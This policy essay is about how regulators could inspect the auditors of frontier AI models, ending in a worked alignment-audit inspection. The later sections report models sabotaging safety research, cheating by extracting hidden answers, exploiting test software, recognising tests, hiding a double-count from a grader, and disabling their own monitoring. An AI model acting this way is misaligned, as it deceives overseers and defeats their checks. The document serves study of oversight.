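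Relying on consent is unlikely to achieve much, because companies and firms with bad results have the most reason to refuse. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the reports on audits with the two lower grades, a few months after the firm has had a chance to do any missing work. There would have been 24 such reports in 2025/26. The FRC would need a new law to publish without consent, and it should first check that different inspectors would give the same file the same grade.

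### Fewer graded inspections

The FRC (2025) proposed in August 2025 to put more weight on firms' own quality-management systems, much as the PCAOB now plans to do. As its confidence in a firm's system grew, it would rely on it more. The larger firms might then have fewer graded inspections, which would free inspectors for three other kinds of review:

- corroboratory inspections, to test whether a firm's own reviews of its audits are reliable
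- follow-up inspections, to see whether a firm has fixed problems in a particular audit
- thematic inspections, to study one part of the work across several audits.

The FRC also proposed dropping the expectation that it would inspect the audits of all of the 350 largest listed companies within five years, and said it had already stopped working to that schedule. It would no longer publicly divide firms into tiers, because people had treated the tiers as a league table. It asked how much of its assessment of each firm it should publish.

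The FRC set out its revised approach in March 2026. For the next cycle it plans 66 graded inspections at the Big Four, down from the 79 it has just completed. KPMG's number falls the most, from 20 to 15. If one in ten of KPMG's audits deserved a lower grade, that cut would raise the chance that a random sample misses all of them from 12% to 21%. Each of the four firms will also have one ungraded follow-up inspection.

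The FRC says it is directing its effort better, not reducing it. BDO, for example, will have more graded inspections than normal, plus four follow-ups. This seems right, but reducing the scope of inspections at the smallest firms is harder to justify, since firms outside the largest six have the weakest results. The FRC is instead coaching some of these firms on their quality systems, and has paused most of the special reporting it required from those under conditions. Coaching may help a firm that wants to improve, but inspectors still need to check whether its audits get better.

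BDO also shows the danger of relying on a firm's own checks. In 2025 its internal reviewers graded 89% of the audits they read as good or acceptable, while FRC inspectors put 50% of the audits they read in the top two grades. The two groups read different kinds of audits, and BDO's more recent audits may be better. But BDO concluded that the serious faults in its quality system were not pervasive, and the FRC found that the firm hadn't sufficiently justified this conclusion. The proposed corroboratory inspections could show how reliable such internal grades are, if FRC inspectors re-read the same files.

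### Why finding rates differ between countries

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators surveys audit regulators every year. In 2025, regulators from 52 jurisdictions took part, and 35% of the audits they inspected had findings. That share had fallen from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 before rising again, Accounting Today reports. The forum called the recent increase "a troubling trend" and asked the networks to find the cause.

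In the latest inspections, 9% of Big Four audits in Britain received one of the lower two grades, and the PCAOB's deficiency rate for the Big Four was 8%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two regulators count different things. One EY audit in Britain got a lower grade partly because the partner in charge had worked on the client for longer than the ethical rules allow. The PCAOB's deficiency rate leaves out such breaches. American inspectors also review auditors' opinions on internal control, which gives them more work in which to find faults.

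The British rate depends heavily on the line between key and other findings. FRC inspectors made some kind of finding in 49% of the inspections that covered impairment. If every audit with a finding counted as deficient, Britain's rate would look much worse even with the same audits.

The deficiency rate a regulator finds also depends on which audits it inspects. Suppose two countries have equally good auditors, and in each country 40% of high-risk audits and 10% of low-risk audits are deficient. A regulator that inspects only high-risk audits will find a rate of 40%, while one that inspects equal numbers of each will find 25%. The rate also rises with the number of areas inspectors review in each audit. If each area has an independent 10% chance of a deficiency, inspectors who review three areas will find at least one deficiency in 27% of audits, and those who review six will find at least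 one in 47%.

A country with a high rate of deficient audits may therefore have bad auditors or demanding inspectors. To tell which, regulators could exchange a few anonymised files and grade them independently. If British and American inspectors graded the same file differently, the difference would come from their standards rather than the audit.

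## Laws and proposals for overseeing the auditors of frontier AI

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of the companies that develop frontier models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Two proposals written for Congress would go further and license some of the auditors. But none of the audit provisions in the law or the two proposals requires an official to inspect an auditor's files, which is the main part of the PCAOB's work.

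### Licensing an auditor and inspecting its work

A licensing official reviews an applicant's staff, methods and ties to the industry to decide whether it may conduct audits. An inspector later reads the record of a completed audit and checks whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

Suppose a licensed auditor's approved plan calls for 500 long tests of whether a model will sabotage its developer's code. The auditor falls behind schedule, runs only 60 of them and reports that it found no sabotage. The plan on file with the licensing office still lists 500 tests, so only someone who compared it with the record of that audit would notice the difference.

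BF Borgers stayed registered through years of poor results in PCAOB inspections. An overseer therefore needs the power to inspect auditors and to revoke their licences, and it needs to use its inspection findings when deciding who may keep a licence.

### What Illinois will require

The Illinois law covers "large frontier developers", meaning those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law. The law firm Cooley notes that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier models requires such an audit.

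The auditor mostly checks whether a developer has followed its own plan. Each developer must publish this plan, called a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The listed causes include a model that evades its developer's control, so a framework should deal with alignment. But a developer with weak tests for deception could pass the audit if it described those tests and carried them out.

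The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but it needs no licence. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In American accounting, that phrase refers to a detailed set of rules, but auditors of frontier models have no comparable rules yet.

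The Senate's text requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Its audit provisions don't require the auditor to keep any workpapers, and they let the developer forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove anything from the building. Developers have good reason to want these limits, since leaked workpapers could help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards. But an auditor who leaves without records can't later show what the conclusion was based on. A better rule would let the developer keep the complete workpapers locked on its own premises, where officials could read them.

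The audit provisions do not assign anyone to inspect the auditor. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency receive a redacted copy of the report. Another clause exempts the auditor's workpapers from freedom of information requests if officials receive them, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to see them sometimes.

Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's frontier AI law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The office can sue over a false report, but it is less likely to have staff who can judge the quality of a test for deception.

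Cooley notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to have independent audits, and that Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment. Neither law is specifically about frontier models.

### The two federal texts

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would require every large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal licence to audit AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, would issue the licences.

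Obernolte's later House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (July 22, 2026), would keep the IVOs but move the job of licensing them from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. Congress has not enacted the bill, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The FRONTIER Act has two layers of audit. A developer that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. This requirement closely follows the Illinois model, including its unlicensed auditor and limits on copying. A developer that has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years would also need a licensed IVO.

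| | Illinois, yearly audit | June draft, IVO audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may audit** | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO with a licence from CAISI | An IVO with a licence from the Under Secretary |
| **Who picks the auditor** | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| **What record must survive** | The report | The report and supporting materials, for five years | The report and supporting materials, for five years |
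| **Who reviews finished work** | Nobody named | CAISI reviews the results and can order a repeat | The Under Secretary can ask for the file and order a repeat |
| **What a bad auditor can lose** | No licence to lose | Its licence, with milder discipline also possible | Its licence |

An IVO has a harder job than the auditor in Illinois because it must judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, not only whether the developer followed them. Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

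Suppose a model will probably bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the worst accident it might cause would do $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of the accident is 0.1%, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, so two honest IVOs might disagree about it. A reviewer could still ask what evidence an IVO had for an estimate of 0.1%.

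The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This improves on Illinois, where the developer gets the report first and officials get a redacted version up to 30 days later.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside audits. If it passes soon, Illinois will probably be unable to enforce its audit requirement before the first audit, although lawyers could dispute what counts as "new".

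### Who could read an IVO's file

The FRONTIER Act gives the government most of what it would need to inspect an IVO. The IVO and the developer must each keep the full report and "materials supporting the report" for five years, and must show them to the Under Secretary or the US attorney general on request. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

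But the bill does not require the Under Secretary to use these powers, who could comply without ever asking to see a file. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, sets how often the PCAOB must inspect each firm. The June draft made CAISI responsible for "receiving and reviewing the results" of IVOs' audits and for publishing regular summaries of them. The July bill omits both duties, though the Under Secretary could restore them by regulation.

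The bill also doesn't require a different IVO to do the repeat assessment. The original IVO may make the same mistake again, and it would be embarrassed to find one in its first assessment.

No rule specifies what the file must contain. PCAOB standards require enough detail for an experienced outsider to follow the work, whereas "materials supporting the report" might mean a complete log of every test or a folder of slides. The Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and could use them to specify the file's contents.

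Regular inspection would be a small job at first. If six developers needed an IVO and each had two reports a year, inspectors would have 12 files to read, and a small team might read them all. Congress could require regular inspection with one sentence of legislation.

A clause in the June draft might make it harder for CAISI to discipline IVOs. Information that a "covered entity" gives to CAISI may not be used by any government to regulate that entity's related activity. The definition includes private bodies with a demonstrated ability to evaluate advanced AI systems, which describes an IVO. Under a literal reading, an IVO could give CAISI a file proving that it had skipped its tests, and CAISI could not use the file against it. This is almost certainly unintended, since the draft also directs CAISI to discipline IVOs. The clause does not appear in the July bill.

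Both federal texts exempt IVOs' reports and supporting materials from freedom of information requests, but neither has a rule like the one that keeps PCAOB inspection records out of private lawsuits. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in litigation and advises them to consider how legal privilege applies to the audit. A developer that follows this advice may prefer an auditor who writes little down. Congress could protect what an IVO tells an inspector while leaving the IVO's original audit file open to the courts, as it did for accountants.

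### How an IVO could lose its licence

An applicant for a licence under the FRONTIER Act must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate.

The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the plan turns out to be misleading, if the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously harms its work, if the IVO stops being independent, or if its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if the IVO breaks its other duties under the bill. Most of these grounds concern the quality of the auditor's work, but the Under Secretary could rarely establish them without looking at some of the auditor's files.

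The Under Secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. Under the June draft, this would apply even to an IVO that had warned about the problem. The July bill exempts an IVO that identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

The exception is fair, but it doesn't go far enough. Suppose one IVO tests a model carefully and misses a hidden tendency that no known method could have found. Another just changes the dates on its previous report, but the model it was supposed to test happens to be safe. If the hidden tendency comes to light, this provision would require revoking the careful IVO's licence but not the careless one's. Under accounting rules, the test is whether the auditor had enough evidence at the time, and the bill should use the same test.

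The penalties are also badly matched to smaller faults. A developer that breaks the assessment rules faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings but sets no fine, though the general law against lying to federal agencies would still apply. The PCAOB can fine a firm, or bar one partner and let the rest continue. If the main punishment is to close an IVO, and only two or three exist, an Under Secretary will be reluctant to use it. The June draft was better because it let CAISI suspend or "otherwise discipline" an IVO.

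A licence also protects an IVO from lawsuits. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would need "clear and convincing evidence" of that. A company that lost $1 billion could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

Some immunity may be justified, because one lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt any IVO, and without protection few organisations might take the work. But fear of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors careful, so a law that removes that fear for IVOs should replace it with another check, most obviously regular inspection.

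### Proposals for an auditor of auditors

Researchers proposed this kind of oversight before legislators took it up. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and argued for an audit oversight board for AI. The paper focused mostly on biased or faulty software in hiring, policing and medicine, not on models that deceive their developers.

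The comparison covers how a scheme chooses what to audit, how independent its auditors are, what access and legal protection they get, what professional standards they must meet, and what happens after the audit. AI lagged furthest behind on access. Every system in the comparison gave auditors some way to see confidential information, while outside auditors of AI products often struggled to get any.

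In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the body could revoke bad auditors' accreditation or punish them in other ways. They also want it to be able to change its methods as fast as private companies do. Several of the contributors work at organisations that already test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so some of the people asking for this oversight would probably be subject to it.

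Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. This limits what any second-tier body could achieve today, because an inspector can confirm that a low-level audit recorded the company's claims correctly without learning whether those claims are true.

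Two other recommendations come closer to inspection. The first is that auditors make their procedures reproducible where they can, so that someone else could repeat a test. The second is that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for published studies of the quality of the audits.

It would be a mistake for an overseer of AI auditors to depend on voluntary funding from AI companies, as the former Public Oversight Board depended on accounting firms. By contrast, the law requires issuers to fund the PCAOB.

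The proposal by Brundage and colleagues keeps the overseer outside a government department, unlike the FRONTIER Act. Under the Act, a commerce secretary could dismiss an Under Secretary who was too strict with a favoured company. The PCAOB's history suggests that being a private body gives an overseer only limited protection, because the SEC can dismiss PCAOB members too. A board with several members and its own income from fees would still be harder to redirect quickly than one official.

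### Certificates and unlicensed auditors

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, made certification voluntary. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain some protection in injury lawsuits.

The reward gives developers a reason to take part even though the law doesn't require it. It also gives them a reason to look for a lenient certifier, which could attract clients as BF Borgers did. If a certificate weakens injured people's legal claims, the state should inspect the certifier's work at least as closely as it would in a compulsory scheme.

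Illinois requires no licence for its auditors, and neither does the FRONTIER Act for its yearly compliance audit. Without licensing, new auditors can start sooner, and officials can't keep out a critic of the industry or insist on an outdated method. But a developer can also keep hiring a bad auditor. Inspectors with the power to bar auditors could prevent this, and might protect the public better than licences with no follow-up checks.

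### Whether the industry would capture its auditors

Auditors who depend on the companies they audit may stop being critical of them. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring software company that commissioned an audit from a consulting company. HireVue controlled the publication of the results, which created a conflict of interest in how they were reported.

This dependence is worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients. PwC audits well over a thousand issuers and can survive losing one. An IVO with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

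The sponsors respond by attaching conditions to the licence. IVOs must disclose their funding sources and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the government's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, must report every year on their independence. But the bill leaves the definition of a conflict of interest to regulations, and it is hard to say what independence means for an organisation funded by fees from the industry it audits. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the terms of engagement, require a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgently seek other ways to pay auditors. A central pool that assigned and paid auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be the most direct alternative.

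The licensing agency could be captured as well. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, replies on the June draft that state attorneys general could receive the audit reports and enforce the law, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure." This is a good safeguard if the federal government ignores a dangerous developer, but it does less about a bad IVO, because state officials could not revoke the IVO's licence or demand its supporting materials.

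### Whether there are enough experts

Few people can tell whether a test for deception in a frontier model was sound, and developers pay them very well. Any two-tier scheme needs such people at the developer, the auditor and the body that inspects the auditor. Independence rules further reduce the number of candidates, because the people who know most about these models have usually worked on them.

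Trahan's office argues that private IVOs would be "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and could use the same technology as the developers. This is a fair case for using private auditors, but it doesn't settle who should oversee them.

The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which now gets $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The $100 million is less than a third of the PCAOB's 2026 budget, but CAISI would oversee far fewer audits. The July bill authorises no money for overseeing IVOs. Its fees on developers cover only the cost of registering them. Unless Congress finds the money elsewhere, the Under Secretary may have the legal power to read an IVO's files but no staff qualified to do so.

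The July bill allows for the supply of auditors to grow slowly. Developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first IVO with room for clients was licensed, and an IVO could subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for it. The Government Accountability Office would count the IVOs each year and report on whether they could meet demand, but it would not have to report on the quality of their assessments.

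### Whether weak methods would become the rule

A government that approves auditors' methods early may preserve bad ones. An IVO with an approved plan takes a risk if it departs from that plan, even to try a better method. Developers will also learn to pass the tests they expect.

Official tests can also omit important measurements for years. Raji and colleagues note that the US standards institute regularly tested face recognition software but, before 2019, did not measure how its accuracy differed between groups of people. Once measured, the differences were large: the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

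The sponsors tried to keep audits from becoming outdated. Each applicant must explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and obsolete methods are a ground for revocation. Expert panels would advise on licences. An independent verification organisation (IVO) must send a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds.

The June draft went further and set its whole audit scheme to expire three years after enactment. Trahan's office said the expiry of the draft's limits on state laws would force Congress to stay engaged. But developers would have up to a year before their first audit, which leaves time for only four or five half-yearly rounds. The duty to keep files for five years would also lapse before any file was two and a half years old. The July bill has no expiry date.

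A review every few years would be better than an expiry date if Congress had evidence to base it on. Inspectors who had read the IVOs' files could tell Congress which tests had found real problems and which had become routine. Without inspections, Congress would have to rely on the IVOs and the developers to say whether the methods worked.

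## Inspecting an alignment audit: a worked example

Alignment audits published in the summer of 2026 show roughly what records an official with the power to inspect such audits might find, and where those records might have gaps.

### Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5

The AI developer Anthropic publishes a long report called a system card with each new Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes an automated audit that ran about 1,600 scenarios, mostly handwritten, twice each, for a total of about 3,200 sessions. In every session, one AI model (the investigator) acted out a scenario with Opus 5, for instance by posing as a user or inventing the output of a computer tool. Another model (the judge) then scored Opus 5 on several dozen scales, such as how much it deceived users.

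Experts also read hundreds of transcripts, and software summarised about 1.5 million episodes from the model's training. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on the automated audit. When Anthropic's staff used the model, it sometimes tried to get around restrictions to finish a task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

Anthropic did most of the testing itself, but it gave a pre-release version of Opus 5 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. In one test, the model started partway through a task in which it had apparently already begun the sabotage. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic printed the institute's findings word for word.

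### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. The evaluation mainly measured the model's capabilities rather than its alignment, but it shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

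| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **As failure (its usual rule)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Discards those attempts** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **As success** | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI.

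OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR writes that this review was informally understood to cover only confidential information, and that it didn't change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What outsiders can check now

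The public can read Anthropic's charts and some excerpts, but not the 3,200 transcripts. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, shows how much a reviewer can learn from documents alone. Simula found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal tools. It also found that Anthropic had reported worse results on some safety tests under a reassuring headline, without drawing attention to them. Simula could detect this misleading emphasis from the documents, but not an invented number.

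METR had more to work with in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The report concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work of its developer, Anthropic, which gave METR the unredacted report and other materials. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. The review was fairly close to an inspection, although METR was reviewing Anthropic's own case rather than an outside auditor's work.

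Anthropic has also tried using one of its models as a reviewer. It gave Mythos 5 access to many internal chat channels and asked whether the draft alignment section on Opus 5 was a fair summary. Mythos 5 found that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents, understated the model's overconfidence and referred to its different versions inconsistently. Anthropic revised the draft.

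This review was useful because the reviewer could compare the draft with discussions that no outsider had seen. But it wasn't independent, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and wrote its instructions. Mythos 5 was also the judge in the automated audit, and it continued the sabotage in 13.6% of the UK institute's samples. None of this shows that Mythos 5 reviewed the draft dishonestly, but a regulator shouldn't accept its review in place of an inspection.

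### Choosing what to inspect

Suppose an IVO audits a new model using the same design, with 1,600 scenarios run twice, and reports finding no tendency in the model to sabotage safety research. Both the audit and its inspection are invented.

With so few IVO reports a year, inspectors could look at all of them. The IVO would know that an inspection was coming, but it wouldn't have to know which tests the inspectors would examine. KPMG could use a stolen list because the list existed before its auditors had closed their files. An IVO's inspectors could wait until it had locked its file and then draw the sample by computer, so that no list existed while the file could still be changed.

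The IVO could lock the file by sending the inspectors a digital fingerprint of it on the day it signed its report. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone changes a single word. Accounting firms could do the same, and a fingerprint would have exposed the altered workpapers at Deloitte Brazil. It wouldn't expose a file that was already false when the auditor locked it.

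In the example, the inspectors draw 200 of the 3,200 completed sessions at random. They also ask for all 90 sessions that the IVO started and then discarded.

### Reading the file

The inspectors check which version of the model the IVO tested. Versions are easy to confuse because a developer saves many during training, and further training can change how a model behaves. The UK institute reran its tests on the release versions of the older Claude models but tested Opus 5 only before release. Anthropic's study of Opus 5's internal activity mostly used an early version. Both disclosed this, and neither acted improperly. In the example, the IVO ran its 300 longest sessions on a version from three weeks before release and didn't mention this in its report.

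Test settings matter too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack Claude, mislabelled some runs as "without thinking". A default setting had changed, which let the model reason before answering. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.39% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one such test. In September, with the correct setting, the figure was 3.57%. In the later test, some requests also went to other models, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

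An inspector could find this kind of mistake quickly if the file recorded the settings of every run, because a computer could compare those settings with the labels. Financial auditors have no such automatic record of how carefully someone counted a shelf of pumps.

Next, people reread the 200 transcripts to check the judge's scores, and they agree with every score. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if the judge had missed sabotage in 48 of the 3,200 sessions, a sample of 200 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of those 48.

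The inspectors should also have a model from another company rescore a larger sample, because related models may share faults. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

The main problem is that the IVO labelled all 90 discarded sessions "technical error" and never read them. In 11 of them, the model had switched off the software that recorded its actions shortly before the session crashed. It may have been trying to fix a fault, or it may have been trying to avoid oversight. Discarding failed runs is normal, and METR was right to show how its estimate would change if it discarded the runs with cheating. But when bad behaviour can cause a crash, an auditor who discards crashed sessions unread may lose the most important evidence.

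Finally, the file should record what the developer didn't let the IVO see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research (not its alignment), it had 10 business days with the model and relied partly on information it wasn't allowed to disclose. An inspector would need to see such confidential information too, or part of the evidence would be missing.

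### Running the tests again

An inspector of AI audits can rerun the auditor's test on last December's model, whereas PCAOB inspectors can't go back and count last December's inventory. This takes computer time but doesn't rely on anyone's memory of what happened.

Auditors can also search old transcripts for behavior they didn't know to look for at the time, which they can't do with an old inventory count. During testing of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in the test software to read files it shouldn't have been able to access. The partner then searched its earlier records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing.

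The partner also fixed the weakness before testing Opus 5, so Anthropic has no evidence of what Opus 5 would have done in the same situation. An auditor therefore has to keep the test software as well as the transcripts.

Models change and disappear. By the time Simula published its review, Anthropic had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users to comply with a US export-control order. The developer should have to store the exact version that the auditor tested, with its own digital fingerprint, for as long as the auditor keeps the file. It could keep this copy on its premises and let inspectors test it there. The serious weakness is that a dishonest developer could run a different model on its computers.

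Inspectors also need to be able to run the tests themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which Kenya's AI safety institute designed tests, while Singapore and the UK led the testing. No record shows Kenya running a model, and the paper notes that this doesn't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation on its own. An inspectorate that depended on an IVO to rerun the IVO's own tests would be in a similar position.

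Repeating a test may give a different result because a model's outputs are partly random. If a model sabotages its work 30% of the time in one scenario, two runs have a 49% chance of showing no sabotage (0.7²), while ten runs have only about a 3% chance (0.7^10). Inspectors should therefore run each scenario many times and report the spread of results, instead of treating any difference from the original result as a mistake.

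In the example, the inspectors rerun 100 scenarios ten times each on the release version. The model sabotages its work in 6 of the 1,000 runs. All six come from one scenario, in which the model has to choose between finishing its task and reporting a flaw in an earlier version of itself. The average of 0.6% doesn't show that the sabotage is concentrated in one scenario. It also matters how many different starting situations the UK institute used for its 1,482 samples, because we would learn less from 20 situations than from 500. Its published findings don't give the number.

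The IVO had run the bad scenario twice and seen nothing wrong. If the model misbehaves in 60% of runs, two clean runs would happen 16% of the time. The miss therefore doesn't prove that the IVO's audit was poor, just as a later restatement doesn't prove that a financial audit was. But the inspectors have learned something about the model itself, which PCAOB inspectors can rarely do with a company's accounts. The IVO's inspectors should report what they found to the developer and the government immediately, whatever grade they give the audit.

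### When the model recognises the test

Repeating a test doesn't help if the model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. The UK institute showed Opus 5 pairs of real usage data and an artificial copy, and the model picked out the real one 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet in the institute's main sabotage test, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time. The institute couldn't tell whether the model sometimes recognised a test and acted on this without mentioning it.

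Anthropic found something similar when it gave Opus 5 an expense audit. The model noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its written reasoning, it planned to include both charges and point out the overlap. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the output included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had told Opus 5 about a grader. Opus 5 then reported the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. The translation may be inaccurate, but an inspector who read only the transcript would have had no hint that the model might have been considering a grader.

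No method fully solves this problem yet. The institute used new techniques to make its tests more realistic, and Anthropic bases some scenarios on real sessions. An IVO can also look for the same behaviour in records of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Inspectors should at least require the IVO to measure how often the model could recognise its tests and report that figure beside the main result. The IVO in the example did this properly.

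### Grading the evidence

PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards, but nobody has agreed how much evidence an alignment audit needs. Even the requirements for auditors' access are vague. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

One starting point is AEF-1, a standard cited by Adan and colleagues that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The evaluator must be able to ask the model open-ended questions, have enough computing power and time, and control the methods and how the results are presented. An audit can meet these conditions and still be bad, but one that fails them probably can't support a strong conclusion.

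Until better standards exist, inspectors can ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion as the auditor worded it. The UK institute's statement that Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples needs only an accurate count. The claim that Opus 5 rarely sabotages safety research in real use would need much more evidence, and the institute says it can't be confident of this. An inspector should also accept METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol as worded, because METR disclosed that it relied on OpenAI's figures. The conclusion would be deficient if METR had presented it as its own measurement.

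Under this approach, an auditor could avoid all criticism by concluding almost nothing, so the law would have to specify the questions an audit must answer.

The invented IVO reported finding no tendency in the model to sabotage safety research. But it had never read the 11 sessions in which the model switched off the recording software, and it had run its longest tests on an older version of the model. It therefore did not have enough evidence for its conclusion when it signed the report. An inspector could give this grade without deciding whether the model was dangerous or how many scenarios would have been enough.

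### Inspectors who know the auditors

Few people can judge these audits, and many of them have worked together. The UK institute's techniques for realistic tests came partly from joint research with Anthropic, whose model it was testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, and METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for this work, which removes one conflict of interest. But it accepts access and free use of the models, which a developer could stop providing.

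Such collaboration produces better tests, so banning it would be a mistake. Inspectors should disclose their past work with the auditor and the developer, and someone without those ties should approve the grade. Much of the inspection doesn't require an alignment expert. A software tester or a former financial inspector could have found the wrong model version and the 90 unread sessions. Experts would mainly have to judge whether the scenarios were good, and friendship could do the most harm there.

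### Correcting and publishing

As in accounting, the IVO should have to do the missing work. In the example, it has to rerun the 300 long sessions on the release version, read the discarded ones and issue a new report. This could take days, whereas a financial auditor might have to wait for a client's suppliers to answer letters.

Financial accounts describe a fixed period, but a model stays in use while its developer keeps changing it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Otherwise, a correction might arrive after the developer has replaced the model. If the model has changed, the IVO should also test the new version. It should still correct the old report, because the old version may remain in use and the next audit may rely on the same methods.

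Publishing everything would be unwise because transcripts may contain trade secrets or instructions for getting around safeguards, and developers could train their models to pass any published test. Inspectors could read the transcripts on the developer's premises and publish the deficiency without the prompts. For the invented audit, they could write that the IVO had failed to examine 11 sessions in which the model disabled its monitoring, and name both the IVO and the developer. Leaving out the names, as the PCAOB does with audited companies, would do little to conceal the developer's identity because there are only six to guess from.

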